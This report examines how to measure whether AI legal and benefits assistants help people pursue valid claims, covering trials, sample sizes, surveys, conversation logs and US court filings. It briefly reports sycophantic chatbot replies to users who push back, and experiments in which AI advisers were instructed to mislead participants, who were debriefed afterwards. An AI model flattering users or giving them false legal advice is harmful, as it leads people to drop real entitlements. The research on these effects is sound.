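The randomised trials of AI legal and benefits help have mostly studied the people who advise claimants. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, tested a chatbot that answers questions about benefit rules. In the trial, 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions, with random assignment determining whether they saw the chatbot's reply. The chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40 percent, and more on difficult questions. Several members of the team work for Nava, the company that built it. The trial did not measure whether clients applied for benefits.

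Nava also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County. About 65 percent of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use fell over time. An assistant that performs well in a trial can have little effect on clients if staff stop using it.

In a pilot with legal aid organisations, all participants had access to AI tools and a random subset also got extra training and support. According to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*, 88 percent of those with extra support reported positive effects, compared with 62 percent of the rest. The trial therefore measured the value of the extra support, based on reports from people who knew whether they had received it.

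Trials involving the public are only starting. In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, more than half of tenants filed no answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, in which the landlord wins because the tenant did not respond. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes a randomised trial there of redesigned court notices, text reminders and free online access to court documents. The same team is piloting an AI tool that asks people about their case and refers them to suitable legal help. Another helps court staff spot legal errors in default judgments before the court enters them, which could protect tenants who never ask for advice. There are no results yet.

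### From belief to remedy

The studies so far have measured different things, from what people believed to whether they kept their homes. A deployer has to choose which of these its own trial will measure.

| Step | In the heater case | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The tenant thinks the landlord has to repair it | A question after the chat |
| Intention | The tenant plans to text the landlord | A request to describe, in their own words, what they will do |
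| First step | The tenant saves a draft message | The assistant's logs |
| Claim | The tenant sends it | A follow-up survey, or the landlord's records |
| Response | The landlord agrees, refuses or does not reply | The same sources |
| Remedy | The heater works | A later survey or a repair record |

Belief is the easiest outcome to measure but the furthest from whether people get what they are entitled to. Suppose a good answer raises the share of tenants who know that the landlord has to repair the heater from 40 to 80 percent. If only half of the people it persuades plan to act, half of those send a message, and half of those get a repair, the share with a working heater rises by 5 points. About 20 people in each group would be enough to detect the change in belief, but detecting a rise in repairs from 10 to 15 percent would take about 680 in each group.

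Asking people about a legal problem can change how they think about it. A tenant asked whether the landlord is responsible for a broken heater may think about blame for the first time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) records people's answers before and after they talk to an adviser, which shows whose mind the conversation changed. A deployer testing legal advice should ask half of the participants only afterwards. If the people who were also asked beforehand make claims more often, the question itself had an effect.

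The wording of questions about intentions also affects the answers. When Furth-Matzkin let people describe their plans freely, no more than a quarter mentioned legal advice or legal action. When the third experiment asked people directly how likely they were to consult a lawyer, more than half said they probably would. The landlord had by then refused to pay, which explains some of the increase, but a direct question also prompts people to think of a lawyer. Surveys of actual behaviour find that far fewer people use one. An open question gives a more believable count, though someone has to sort the replies.

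The deployer should also measure how often people with no valid claim pursue one. If a new version of the assistant raises claiming by 10 percentage points both among tenants whose heater broke down and among tenants who broke it themselves, it is encouraging people to claim without helping them tell whether they should. A housing specialist can judge which claims are valid from the facts each person gave, without knowing which version the person used.

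### Three ways to run a trial

The simplest trial compares two accurate versions of the assistant. When a tenant asks how to keep a cold flat warm, one version might answer only that question, while the other adds that landlords normally have to repair the heating and that the tenant has to report the fault. The deployer assigns each person to a version at random and keeps them on it when they come back, because randomly assigning each conversation could show a tenant both versions.

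The assignment can be simple. For the Los Angeles trial they registered, Bernal and Caspi (2026, *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*) use the last digit of the court's case number, which the clerk gives out in order before anyone knows much about the case. They will then check that the groups match on features such as the type of landlord and the neighbourhood. The deployer of an assistant could use a random number attached to each account. It should count everyone under the version they were assigned, including those who closed the chat after one line. The two versions may drive away different people, so dropping those who left could make the groups differ.

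Comparing versions measures the effect of the change, but not whether people are better off with the assistant than without it. To measure that, the deployer needs some people who do not have it yet. In a staged roll-out, a housing charity that works with 40 councils might launch the assistant in ten of them every two months, in random order, until all 40 have it. Each month, it would compare the councils that have the assistant with those still waiting. Comparing them within the same month keeps the charity from mistaking the effects of winter heater breakdowns or a new law for effects of the assistant.

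A staged roll-out needs a larger sample because tenants in the same council resemble each other. They share landlords, courts and local news, so a hundred tenants from one council provide less evidence than a hundred from all over the country. To adjust for this, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people from each council and ρ (rho) measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 100 people per council and a ρ of 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many people.

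If the assistant is already open to everyone, the deployer can still randomly choose whom to invite to use it. Suppose it invites a random half of a large group of tenants. Of those invited, 30 percent use the assistant and 22 percent go on to make a claim. Of the rest, 10 percent use it and 20 percent make a claim. The invitation therefore raised use by 20 points and claiming by 2 points. If it affected claiming only by getting more people to use the assistant, then the assistant raised claiming by 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 points among the people who used it because they were invited.

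This calculation assumes that the invitation affects people only by getting them to use the assistant, which won't be true if the invitation is badly written. A letter that begins "Is your heating broken? Your landlord may have to fix it" may lead some tenants to text the landlord without opening the assistant. In the British trial of refund letters, a better letter and a reminder were enough to prompt many more claims. The deployer should therefore send both groups the same letter, but leave the link to the assistant out of the comparison group's copy.

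The 10-point figure also applies only to people who used the assistant because of the letter. Those who had already found it may be more determined or more desperate, and the trial cannot measure the assistant's effect on them.

### How many people a trial needs

To compare two groups, the deployer needs roughly this many people in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

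Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who claim in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which is called its power. For a rise from 20 to 25 percent, the terms in brackets sum to 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives about 1,090 people in each group, or 2,180 in all.

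| Rise in the share who claim | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 290 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 |

The last row is the invitation trial described above. In that example, the assistant had a large effect on the people who used it because of the letter, but most recipients ignored the letter, so the trial needs 13,000 people to detect the effect.

These numbers include only people whose results the deployer knows. If only 40 percent of users reply to a follow-up survey, the deployer has to start with about 2,725 people in each group to hear from 1,090. If the trial concerns valid claims and only half of users have one, the starting number doubles to about 5,450. A larger sample does not help if the people who reply differ between the groups, for example because those who won a refund are more willing to answer.

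Testing whether the assistant helps one group more than another takes a much larger trial. Suppose it raises claiming by 10 points among fluent English speakers and by 5 points among people with weaker English. The difference between those effects is 5 points, the same size as the rise in the earlier calculation. If the two groups are equally large, each effect is estimated from half of the people, which doubles its variance, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The trial therefore needs about four times as many people to detect the difference, or 8,720 instead of 2,180.

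The test needs more people if one of the groups is small. When people with weaker English make up a tenth of users, the total rises to about 24,000, because the estimate of the effect on them rests on so few people. The deployer can reduce the total by recruiting more of them than would turn up by themselves. The test also needs more people if the difference between the groups is smaller, as it probably will be. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points between two groups of equal size takes about 35,000 people.

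Few deployers can run a trial that large alone, but courts can. Bernal and Caspi plan to include 20,000 eviction cases, with 2,000 in each of ten combinations of notice and text reminder. About 40 percent of tenants file an answer under the current notice. If the researchers compared any one combination with the current notice alone, they could detect a change as small as 4.3 percentage points. Half of the cases under each notice will get text reminders, so they can also compare all 10,000 cases with reminders to the 10,000 without and detect a change as small as 1.9 points. They could tell whether reminders work better for one half of tenants than for the other only if the two effects differed by almost 4 points.

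A smaller deployer should pick one comparison between groups, write it down before the trial starts, and report the result with its margin of error. It should not take a non-significant difference as evidence that the assistant helps everyone equally, because a trial of 2,180 people could easily miss the difference between a 10-point gain for one group and a 5-point gain for another.

### Keeping false advice out of real cases

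No deployer should give wrong answers to a random half of users, even though that would be the most direct way to measure the harm they cause. Users come with real problems and have not agreed to risk losing a home or a claim. A correction a month later could arrive after the deadline for claiming.

Leaving a known error in place for half of users amounts to the same thing. If an audit finds that the assistant understates a benefit, the deployer should fix it for everybody at once and try to contact everyone who read the wrong answer. The deployer can properly randomise when it does not know which of two accurate answers is better, such as one that starts with the law and one that starts with the next step. It can also make some people wait for a new assistant, as long as they keep the help they have now.

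Researchers can study false advice safely with imaginary cases, as Furth-Matzkin did, if they correct it afterwards. Otherwise, participants who rent may go home believing the false clause. At the end of the experiment with misleading AI advisers, researchers told participants that the adviser might have been instructed to mislead them, and showed them the right answers beside the answers they gave before and after the conversation. People who quit partway through need the correction too, so the experiment should show it to them when they leave.

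Imaginary cases measure what people intend to do, but a deployer will want to know what they actually do. A laboratory study can get closer to this by giving participants a small, real entitlement. Suppose the rules of a study give a £3 bonus to anyone who finishes a long task, but participants have to ask for it. An AI adviser correctly explains the rule to some of them and wrongly tells others that they don't qualify. The researchers count how many in each group ask, then explain the deception and pay everyone. Comparing the groups would measure how many real claims a wrong answer prevents, though nobody would be afraid to ask for £3, as they might be to pursue a legal right.

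A trial of accurate advice also needs safeguards. The Arizona tenants received real help, and some of them may have fared worse because of it. A deployer testing advice about evictions or dismissals should count lost homes and jobs as well as claims, have someone outside the project review those counts partway through, and agree beforehand how many losses would stop the trial.

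## Asking users what they did after the advice

A trial takes thousands of users and months of waiting. Asking people what they did after an AI answered them is cheaper, but few organisations do so. In *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, Jones (2026) reports on a review that found that the justice system measures whether AI makes it more efficient, not whether AI helps people with their legal problems. Two British studies published in September and October 2026 did ask the public.

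### The Legal Ombudsman's survey

The Legal Ombudsman (LeO) handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. It received 37 percent more complaints in 2025/26 than the year before, and had noticed AI's influence on a growing number of them. It commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 2,196 adults, and reviewed 200 of its own complaint files. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, summarises the results.

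Of the adults surveyed, 22 percent had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year. This presumably includes services such as banks and energy suppliers, because the figure is far too high for complaints about lawyers alone. Of those who had made or considered a complaint, 54 percent had used an AI tool to help them. Among those who had asked it to help them decide whether to complain, 47 percent said it had influenced them not to, 32 percent said it had influenced them to go ahead, and the other fifth said it had made no difference.

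Rose does not say how many people the last set of percentages describes, but there is an upper limit. Twenty-two percent of 2,196 is about 483 people, and 54 percent of those is about 261. If all 261 had asked AI to help them decide, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points on each figure. The margin on the 15-point gap between the figures is wider:

margin = 1.96 × √[(0.47 + 0.32 − 0.15²) ÷ n]

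With n = 261, the margin of error is about 11 points, so AI probably discouraged more of these people than it encouraged. If only half of the 261 had asked for help deciding, the margin would be 15 points and the whole gap could be due to chance.

Even an exact figure would not show that AI reduced the number of complaints. Suppose 100 people asked an AI whether to complain. If all the influence they reported had changed what they did, AI would have prevented 47 complaints and added 32, reducing the total. But if only half of the 47 people would have complained without AI, and 28 of the 32 would not have, AI would have prevented 23.5 complaints and added 28, increasing the total. The survey results are consistent with both cases because the survey did not establish what people would have done without AI.

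It is also unclear whether the missing complaints were valid. A customer whose bank had kept to its terms was better off being told so. Another may have had a good case but been told by the AI that nobody would look at it. A third may have followed the AI's suggestion to call the bank first and got their money back the same day. All three could truthfully say that AI had influenced them not to complain formally. The ombudsman acknowledged that it did not know what guidance people had received or whether it led to fair outcomes.

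The 22 percent excludes people who never considered a formal complaint. For example, a customer who asked a chatbot about an odd bank charge and got a reassuring explanation may never have thought of making one.

### Signs of AI in the complaint files

The ombudsman reviewed 100 files chosen at random from all areas of law and another 100 about buying and selling homes. It found evidence of AI use in 51 percent. The signs included heavy use of bold text, legal references that nobody could substantiate, and complaints without a clear or practical request.

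People can produce the signs of AI writing without using AI, and a careful user can remove them. If the signs appear in 70 percent of the complaints written with AI and 10 percent of the others, then finding them in 51 percent of complaints means that AI had a part in about 68 percent. If they appear in 90 percent and 30 percent, the same finding means that AI had a part in 35 percent. To find out how reliable the signs are, the ombudsman could ask a sample of complainants whether they had used AI.

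The ombudsman also saw a "possible relationship" between heavier AI use and complaints that were harder to resolve. But some of the signs of AI use it looked for, such as a missing request, make a complaint hard to resolve whether or not AI was used. Clear, focused complaints written with AI helped cases progress, and reviewers are most likely to miss the AI use in those. Some complainants also used AI to translate, or to get around communication barriers linked to neurodivergence. In the survey, 75 percent of those who used AI agreed that it had helped them understand complaints processes and feel more confident and better equipped to complain.

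### The JUSTICE study

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes the survey which found that one in six people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help. JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and set quotas to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone on Prolific is comfortable online, so the study probably overstates how many people use chatbots.

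Of the 3,287 respondents, 1,428 reported a legal dispute in the last two years, and 233 of them had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. The researchers invited the 233 to share their conversations, and 77 did. Many of the conversations were about faulty goods, deposits, evictions or dismissals.

The most common requests were direct questions about rights and options. People also asked what happens in court, or pasted in an email from their solicitor and asked for it in plain language. Some wanted to check a solicitor's work. One had learned that their solicitor had used Google Maps to verify a building's height. Legal Futures reported that another asked whether a conveyancer should have requested their mortgage funds without consent.

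Many people wanted help with drafting. They asked the chatbot to make a complaint more forceful or friendlier, or to write the letter from scratch. One person, contacted by a bailiff about council tax on a home they had left months earlier, asked for a phone script. These people had mostly decided to act already. For them, AI is more likely to change how strong the claim is than whether they make it, so a follow-up survey should ask about both.

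Users asked in very different ways. One prompt JUSTICE published begins "Act as a senior UK family law solicitor and strategic divorce advisor". Another is from someone who feared being sacked and felt "a little lost and powerless". In the DLawBench tests, models drew out fewer facts from unsure clients, so the second person may well have got worse advice than the first. JUSTICE has not yet assessed the replies.

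Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for non-users. They were somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline, but less likely to have asked a solicitor (33.9 percent against 44.6 percent). With 233 users and 1,195 non-users, that 10.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It does not show that chatbots replace solicitors, because chatbot users were younger, and younger people may have the kinds of problem that few people take to a solicitor.

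Both of those percentages are surprisingly high, since at most 36 percent of people with a legal problem in the government survey by Ames and colleagues got any legal or professional help. The percentages are probably high because JUSTICE counted people who reported a legal dispute, and people who already see their problem as a legal dispute are more likely to go to a lawyer. JUSTICE probably missed people who blame a cold flat on bad luck, although a chatbot's reply could change more for them.

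### Who uses AI, and who gains

| | Ombudsman's survey | JUSTICE survey |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | Those who made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year | Those who reported a legal dispute in the past two years |
| Number | About 483 | 1,428 |
| Used AI for help | 54% | 16% |
| Younger people | 70% of under-35s | 26% of those aged 18 to 24 |
| Older people | 16% of over-55s | 10% of those aged 55 to 64 |
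| Other groups more likely to use it | People with more education or income | Men and people in work |

Neither 54 nor 16 percent is the share of people who use AI for legal problems in general. A formal complaint has to be written, and many people already use AI for writing. The ombudsman's survey also asked about "an AI tool", which is broader than a chatbot, and use may have grown between the two surveys.

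Both surveys found that use falls with age. JUSTICE found that young people did not have more disputes, so that does not explain their higher use. Age may explain some of the other differences, since people over 55 are less likely to be in work.

The JUSTICE researchers worry that chatbots are widening the justice gap for women, older people and the unemployed, who use them less. That worry is reasonable if chatbots help people get what they are entitled to. But if AI puts off more complainants than it encourages, as the ombudsman's figures suggest, the young and well paid may be abandoning more complaints than anyone else while most over-55s carry on as before. Who gains and who loses depends on what the AI tells each group and how many of the abandoned complaints were valid, which usage figures alone don't show.

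### When to ask, and what

A deployer can do better than a general survey because it knows who its users are and when they asked. The best time to ask about intentions is before the first reply, with one question such as "What are you thinking of doing about this?", because people who gave up may say months later that they never meant to claim. As in a trial, the deployer should ask the early question of only a random half of users.

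Researchers can send a short message about two weeks later to ask whether the tenant has contacted the landlord. By then, most people who are going to take the first step will have done so, and a tenant who has misunderstood the advice may still have time to act on a correction. After about six months, researchers can send a longer questionnaire to find out whether the heater works. Benefit appeals and court cases take longer, so they need a later questionnaire.

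People remember less as time passes. The ombudsman's survey asked about the past year and the JUSTICE survey about the past two. People forget minor problems first, and those are often the ones they dropped, so surveys with long recall periods tend to overstate the share of problems that led to a claim. People's memories also shift to fit what they ended up doing. Someone who gave up on a deposit may remember the chatbot as more discouraging than it was, because that makes the decision easier to accept. The deployer can measure this distortion by asking a few hundred users what the assistant told them and, with their permission, checking their answers against the conversations.

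The questions should describe events and avoid legal words, as those in legal-needs surveys do. "What happened about the heater?" is better than "Did you make a claim?", because a tenant who texted the landlord may not think of that as a claim. The listed answers should include "I left it", and nothing should suggest that this is a failure. For questions about harm, a deployer can borrow from *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI*, a survey for the DRCF, a group of British regulators. The survey covers harm from AI errors and has a section on debt and financial advice. Its questionnaire is in an appendix, and using the same wording would let a deployer compare its users with the public.

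### Whom to compare

Comparing users with non-users is risky because the two groups differ from the start. JUSTICE's chatbot users consulted about twice as many sources as other people, which suggests that they were more determined or had harder problems. Shin, Kim and Shin (*The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, 2026) studied 1.13 million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and found signs of negative selection, meaning that AI users had poorer prospects to begin with. A comparison could therefore make an assistant look better or worse than it is.

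A deployer that cannot randomise can sometimes use an outage instead. If the assistant breaks down for two days, the tenants who try to open it then should be much like those who opened it the week before. The error page can give the number of an advice line and ask permission to get in touch later, so that the deployer can send both groups the same questionnaire. Some tenants who saw the error page will come back once the assistant is working, which shrinks the difference between the groups. A two-day outage may also affect too few people to detect anything but a large effect.

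Comparing users who got correct answers with users who got wrong ones can mislead, because hesitant people may get worse answers and may also be less likely to act on good ones. Hesitancy would then partly explain a low rate of claiming after wrong answers.

### Reaching people who gave up

People who dropped the matter are the hardest to find and the most important for measuring suppression. Suppose 1,000 users had a valid claim and half pursued it. If 50 percent of those who pursued it answer the survey and only 20 percent of those who didn't, the deployer hears from 250 claimants and 100 non-claimants, and concludes that 71 percent claimed.

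Sending the same email again would mostly bring in more claimants, so the deployer should pick about 100 of the 650 who did not reply, at random, and try much harder to reach them, by telephone and with a payment for their time. If it reaches them all, it will find that roughly 38 percent made a claim. Weighting the two results by the size of each group (0.35 × 71 + 0.65 × 38) brings the estimate back to about 50 percent.

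A survey that draws its sample from a list of complainants misses everyone who was put off complaining. Legal Futures' *Lack of trust preventing consumers from complaining to law firms* describes an annual survey for the Legal Services Consumer Panel that includes dissatisfied clients whether or not they complained. Only 51 percent of them knew how to complain to their law firm. The Legal Ombudsman's *Consumer experiences of complaint handling in the legal services market* (2012) followed up people who had come to the ombudsman too early, a group that a study of completed cases would leave out.

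A follow-up survey of an assistant's users should draw from everyone who described a problem to it, including those who left after one reply. The deployer should ask near the start of the conversation for permission to contact users later, because people who leave early won't see a request at the end. Some will refuse permission, and the deployer can check whether they asked about different topics from those who agreed.

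Companies with a new product could plan from the start to ask users what they did after the advice. According to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, the regulator has joined the government's AI Growth Lab, which will let companies test legal products in real conditions under supervision before launch. A test that stopped at the end of the conversation would show little about whether users went on to make a claim.

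### What users cannot report

Surveys miss errors that users never noticed, even when everyone answers honestly. *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people by Uswitch, a price comparison site. Nearly a quarter of those who had asked AI for advice of any kind said that it had been wrong and had caused them a real problem. That figure includes only people who noticed the error. Some others would have had little chance to notice, because 18 percent of everyone surveyed had made a personal decision on a chatbot's advice alone.

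Users are more likely to discover that an AI overstated their rights than that it understated them. A tenant who stops paying rent because a chatbot said it was allowed will soon hear otherwise from the landlord. A tenant wrongly told that a deposit can't be recovered doesn't ask for it, so nobody corrects the mistake. Suppose an assistant overstates users' rights in 50 answers and understates them in another 50. If 30 users discover the first kind of mistake and only 5 discover the second, a survey that relies on users to report mistakes will find overstatement six times as common, although the two are equally frequent. A deployer that acted on these reports would make its assistant more cautious, which could suppress more valid claims.

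Users are also unlikely to notice what the assistant failed to ask. A real homeowner given the foreclosure advice that lawyers criticised in Escher and colleagues' study would probably call it helpful, because it answered the question as they had framed it.

### Reading conversations without exposing users

Conversation logs record what the assistant said, so they do not depend on anyone's memory. The AI companies hold the largest collections. OpenAI publishes figures on the broad topics in a sample of messages from personal ChatGPT accounts. BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?* reports that OpenAI and a Harvard economist had earlier used automated tools to sort 1.5 million chats without reading them.

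Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to legal advice. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one set for each user, and used a model to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Legal matters were one of nine topics and ranked below the fourth largest, personal finance, which made up 11 percent, so there were fewer than about 4,200 conversations about legal matters.

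The method probably undercounts legal problems. Anthropic gave each conversation a single topic, so one about a dismissal may count as career advice and one about a disputed debt as finance. It also left out requests for objective information, so it might have excluded "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" but kept "What should I do about my deposit?" A deployer should allow several topics per conversation and, as legal-needs surveys do, define them by the situation.

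In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) labelled 2,122 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, by whether the person wanted guidance, how they asked and which areas of law were involved. Of the conversations with legal content, 71.1 percent sought personal or practical guidance, most often about rights and options. A quarter of the requests for guidance involved more than one legal topic. Because the researchers enriched the sample, these figures do not show how common such requests are in ordinary use. They also had people check the labels on 200 conversations, and a deployer should do the same.

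Checking matters because legal questions are rare in a general chatbot's logs. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations are about legal problems, and a classifier finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 180 legal conversations and 98 others, so more than a third of the flagged conversations won't be about legal problems.

Logs can show how an assistant responds when users push back. Anthropic's classifier found sycophantic replies in 9 percent of all guidance conversations and 18 percent of those with pushback. But logs show little of what happens outside the conversation. Only 22 percent of people mentioned another source of support to Claude, whereas 94 percent of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey had one. The two groups had different problems, but much of that gap must come from people not telling a chatbot who else they have asked. Anthropic acknowledges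 that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next, and proposes follow-up interviews.

In spring 2026 Anthropic also let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations without seeing them. A researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researcher received only categories and percentages. A group at Stanford found that people were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. A team from Imperial College London audited the privacy of the results.

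This protects users but hides mistakes, because nobody can read a conversation to check whether Claude categorised it correctly. Anthropic explains in an appendix that the groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

A deployer with a smaller log faces a harder privacy problem. Even with names and addresses deleted, a landlord would immediately recognise a conversation about a flat above a chemist's with a heater that failed on 3 November. Escher and colleagues also note that using a chatbot for legal advice can put sensitive information outside legal protections, so the other side might be able to use a stored conversation as evidence. The deployer should set a date for deleting conversations, release only totals, and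 leave out any category that contains just a few people. If the deployer is itself a landlord or a shop, the staff who decide on repairs and refunds must have no access to the conversations, because they could use them against the users.

### Joining the survey to the conversation

Experts can read the conversations that users donate, but users choose what to share. Two thirds of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE study shared nothing. Some may have held back a chat that embarrassed them, or deleted one after the problem went away. People who lost money after bad advice might be more willing to share it, or too ashamed. Even if the 77 donated conversations had been a random sample, there would be a 46 percent chance that none of them showed a failure that occurs in one conversation in a hundred.

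A deployer can reduce this problem by picking conversations at random and asking those users for permission, so users can decline to take part but can't choose which chat to show. A legal specialist then checks each reply against the law without knowing what the user did next, which the follow-up survey records. This identifies people who were misinformed without knowing it, whom neither a survey nor an anonymous log could find on its own.

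The deployer then has to give those people corrected advice while they can still claim. It should keep contact details, separately from the conversations, for everyone who agrees to take part, and have the replies marked within days instead of at the end of the study.

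## Reading court, tribunal and complaint records

Surveys can miss claims because people forget what they did after a chat and many never respond. Courts, tribunals and complaint bodies record each claim when it arrives, whoever made it. Many of these records go back decades, so researchers can see how often people claimed before chatbots existed, and some include the outcome of each claim.

Records over time can show whether the number of claims has changed, whether different people are making them, and whether the claims succeed. Each of these affects how to interpret the others. If claims double and the same share succeed, twice as many people are getting a remedy, but if the number of successes stays the same, the extra claims have taken time and money without producing more remedies. Records omit the claims that nobody made, and they seldom identify who used AI, so researchers infer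 AI use from the timing or the writing of claims.

Most of this research uses data from American federal courts, which publish data on every case. These courts hear disputes under federal law, such as discrimination and consumer credit cases, and disputes over more than $75,000 between people from different states. Filing costs $405, and the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, needs more detail than most state courts require. State courts handle over 90 percent of American civil cases, and a tenant who sued over a broken heater would do so there.

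### More people suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, leaving out those brought by prisoners. The share of cases with a self-represented litigant, a person who goes to court without a lawyer ("pro se" in American courts), stayed near 11 percent for 18 years and then rose.

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Share in the court office's tables | Share in the case-level database |
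|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| 2023 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

The two official sources give different levels because they count slightly different sets of cases, but both show a rise of five to six points since 2022. Self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025.

Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, the people who bring cases. The number of self-represented plaintiffs rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number of self-represented defendants fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Defendants don't choose to be sued, so these figures suggest that people are bringing more claims. In all but six states, people filed more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before AI.

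Shah and Levy sorted 86 official case types by how often people represented themselves before ChatGPT, then divided them into a "simple" group and a "complex" group with about equal caseloads. The simple group includes civil rights, foreclosure and job discrimination, and the complex group includes patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. The courts publish fill-in forms for case types that make up 63 percent of the simple group and none of the complex group. Drafting is therefore probably a bigger part of the work in simple cases, and AI makes drafting easier.

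That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The "simple" group is defined only by how many people already went without a lawyer, so it includes antitrust and racketeering suits. Also, a share that starts near 5 percent can grow by a large proportion while rising only a few percentage points. Shah and Levy counted the entries on each court's docket, the running list of filings and orders in a case. By spring 2025, entries from self-represented cases in the complex group had risen 82 percent per court, while entries per case had hardly changed, so the number of such cases must have risen by about 80 percent. The same calculation for the simple group gives about 88 percent. The simple group still supplied about four fifths of the extra cases, but self-representation grew at a similar rate in both groups, as it might if something other than easier drafting were behind it.

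One cluster of cases does show the use of AI. Self-represented filings in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Almost all the new ones asked the court to order the federal immigration agency to decide a delayed application. Applicants had been sharing instructions online and chose Vermont because its court is small and quick. One guide on Reddit told readers to have Microsoft Copilot draft the papers and then pay a freelance lawyer $150 to polish them. These applicants already knew about the delay and whom to blame, so AI helped them with the last step, making the claim. Vermont's cases belong to the complex group and may explain part of that group's growth, but leaving them out lowers the national share for 2024 by only half a percentage point.

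### New claimants and people who drop their lawyers

A rise in self-represented cases could come from people who would otherwise not have sued, or from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Shah and Levy describe both possibilities with a simple model in which a person compares doing nothing, paying a lawyer and doing the work alone, and AI makes the last option easier.

Suppose a worker expects to win $12,000 with a lawyer who charges $8,000, or $7,000 alone after effort the worker values at $4,000. The lawyer leaves the worker with $4,000 and going alone leaves $3,000, so the worker hires the lawyer. If AI cuts the effort to $1,500, going alone leaves $5,500 and the worker drops the lawyer. A second worker with a smaller case expects $7,000 with the lawyer or $3,000 alone. Before AI, either route would cost this worker $1,000 more than it brought in, so there is no claim. With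 AI, going alone leaves $1,500, and the worker sues. (All the amounts are invented.)

A court record would show the first worker's award falling from $12,000 to $7,000, although the worker ends up with more money. Lower awards or fewer wins among self-represented people therefore do not prove that AI harmed them. Shah and Levy add that an AI may tell people about a claim they did not know they had. Their model treats this as part of the expected award, and court data cannot separate its effect from that of cheaper drafting.

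The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so if many people dropped their lawyers, other clients must have replaced them. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted about 2.8 million federal cases under slightly different rules and found a small fall, from 31,654 to 30,637 represented cases per quarter. Cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter. Even if the entire drop of 1,017 represented cases came from people switching to self-representation, it would account for less than half of that increase. More people could have switched if new clients took their place. Some of the increase could also come from people filing several cases each, but this effect was small in Shah and Levy's early analysis, which could identify people only by surname.

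Some people want a lawyer but cannot get one. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a software manager who approached about 80 lawyers and organisations over his son's rejection by several universities. None took the case, so he and his son used AI to draft discrimination complaints against four of the universities. They have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

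### How the cases end

Recent cases are easy to misread because the quick ones finish first. If half of all cases take six months and half take 18, a researcher who looks at finished cases filed in the past year sees only the quick half. To avoid this, Shah and Levy include only cases filed at least 180 days before their data end, and compare the outcomes of those that finished within 180 days.

| How self-represented cases ended | Before AI | Since AI |
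|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of cases has not detectably changed, but the averages mix the extra cases with the kind people always brought. About three in ten self-represented cases since 2022 are extra, measured against the old average. If the other seven in ten still ended as they used to, judges dismissed about 70 percent of the extra cases, about 30 percent settled, and almost none reached judgment. So the extra cases may be more likely both to fail early and to settle.

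Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The records do not contain the terms, so some of the people who settled may have received very little. Still, the rise is hard to explain if the new cases have no merit. Self-represented cases do make more work for the courts. They take as long as before, but the average one now generates 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. The average for cases with lawyers on both sides also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

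### Complaints that read like AI

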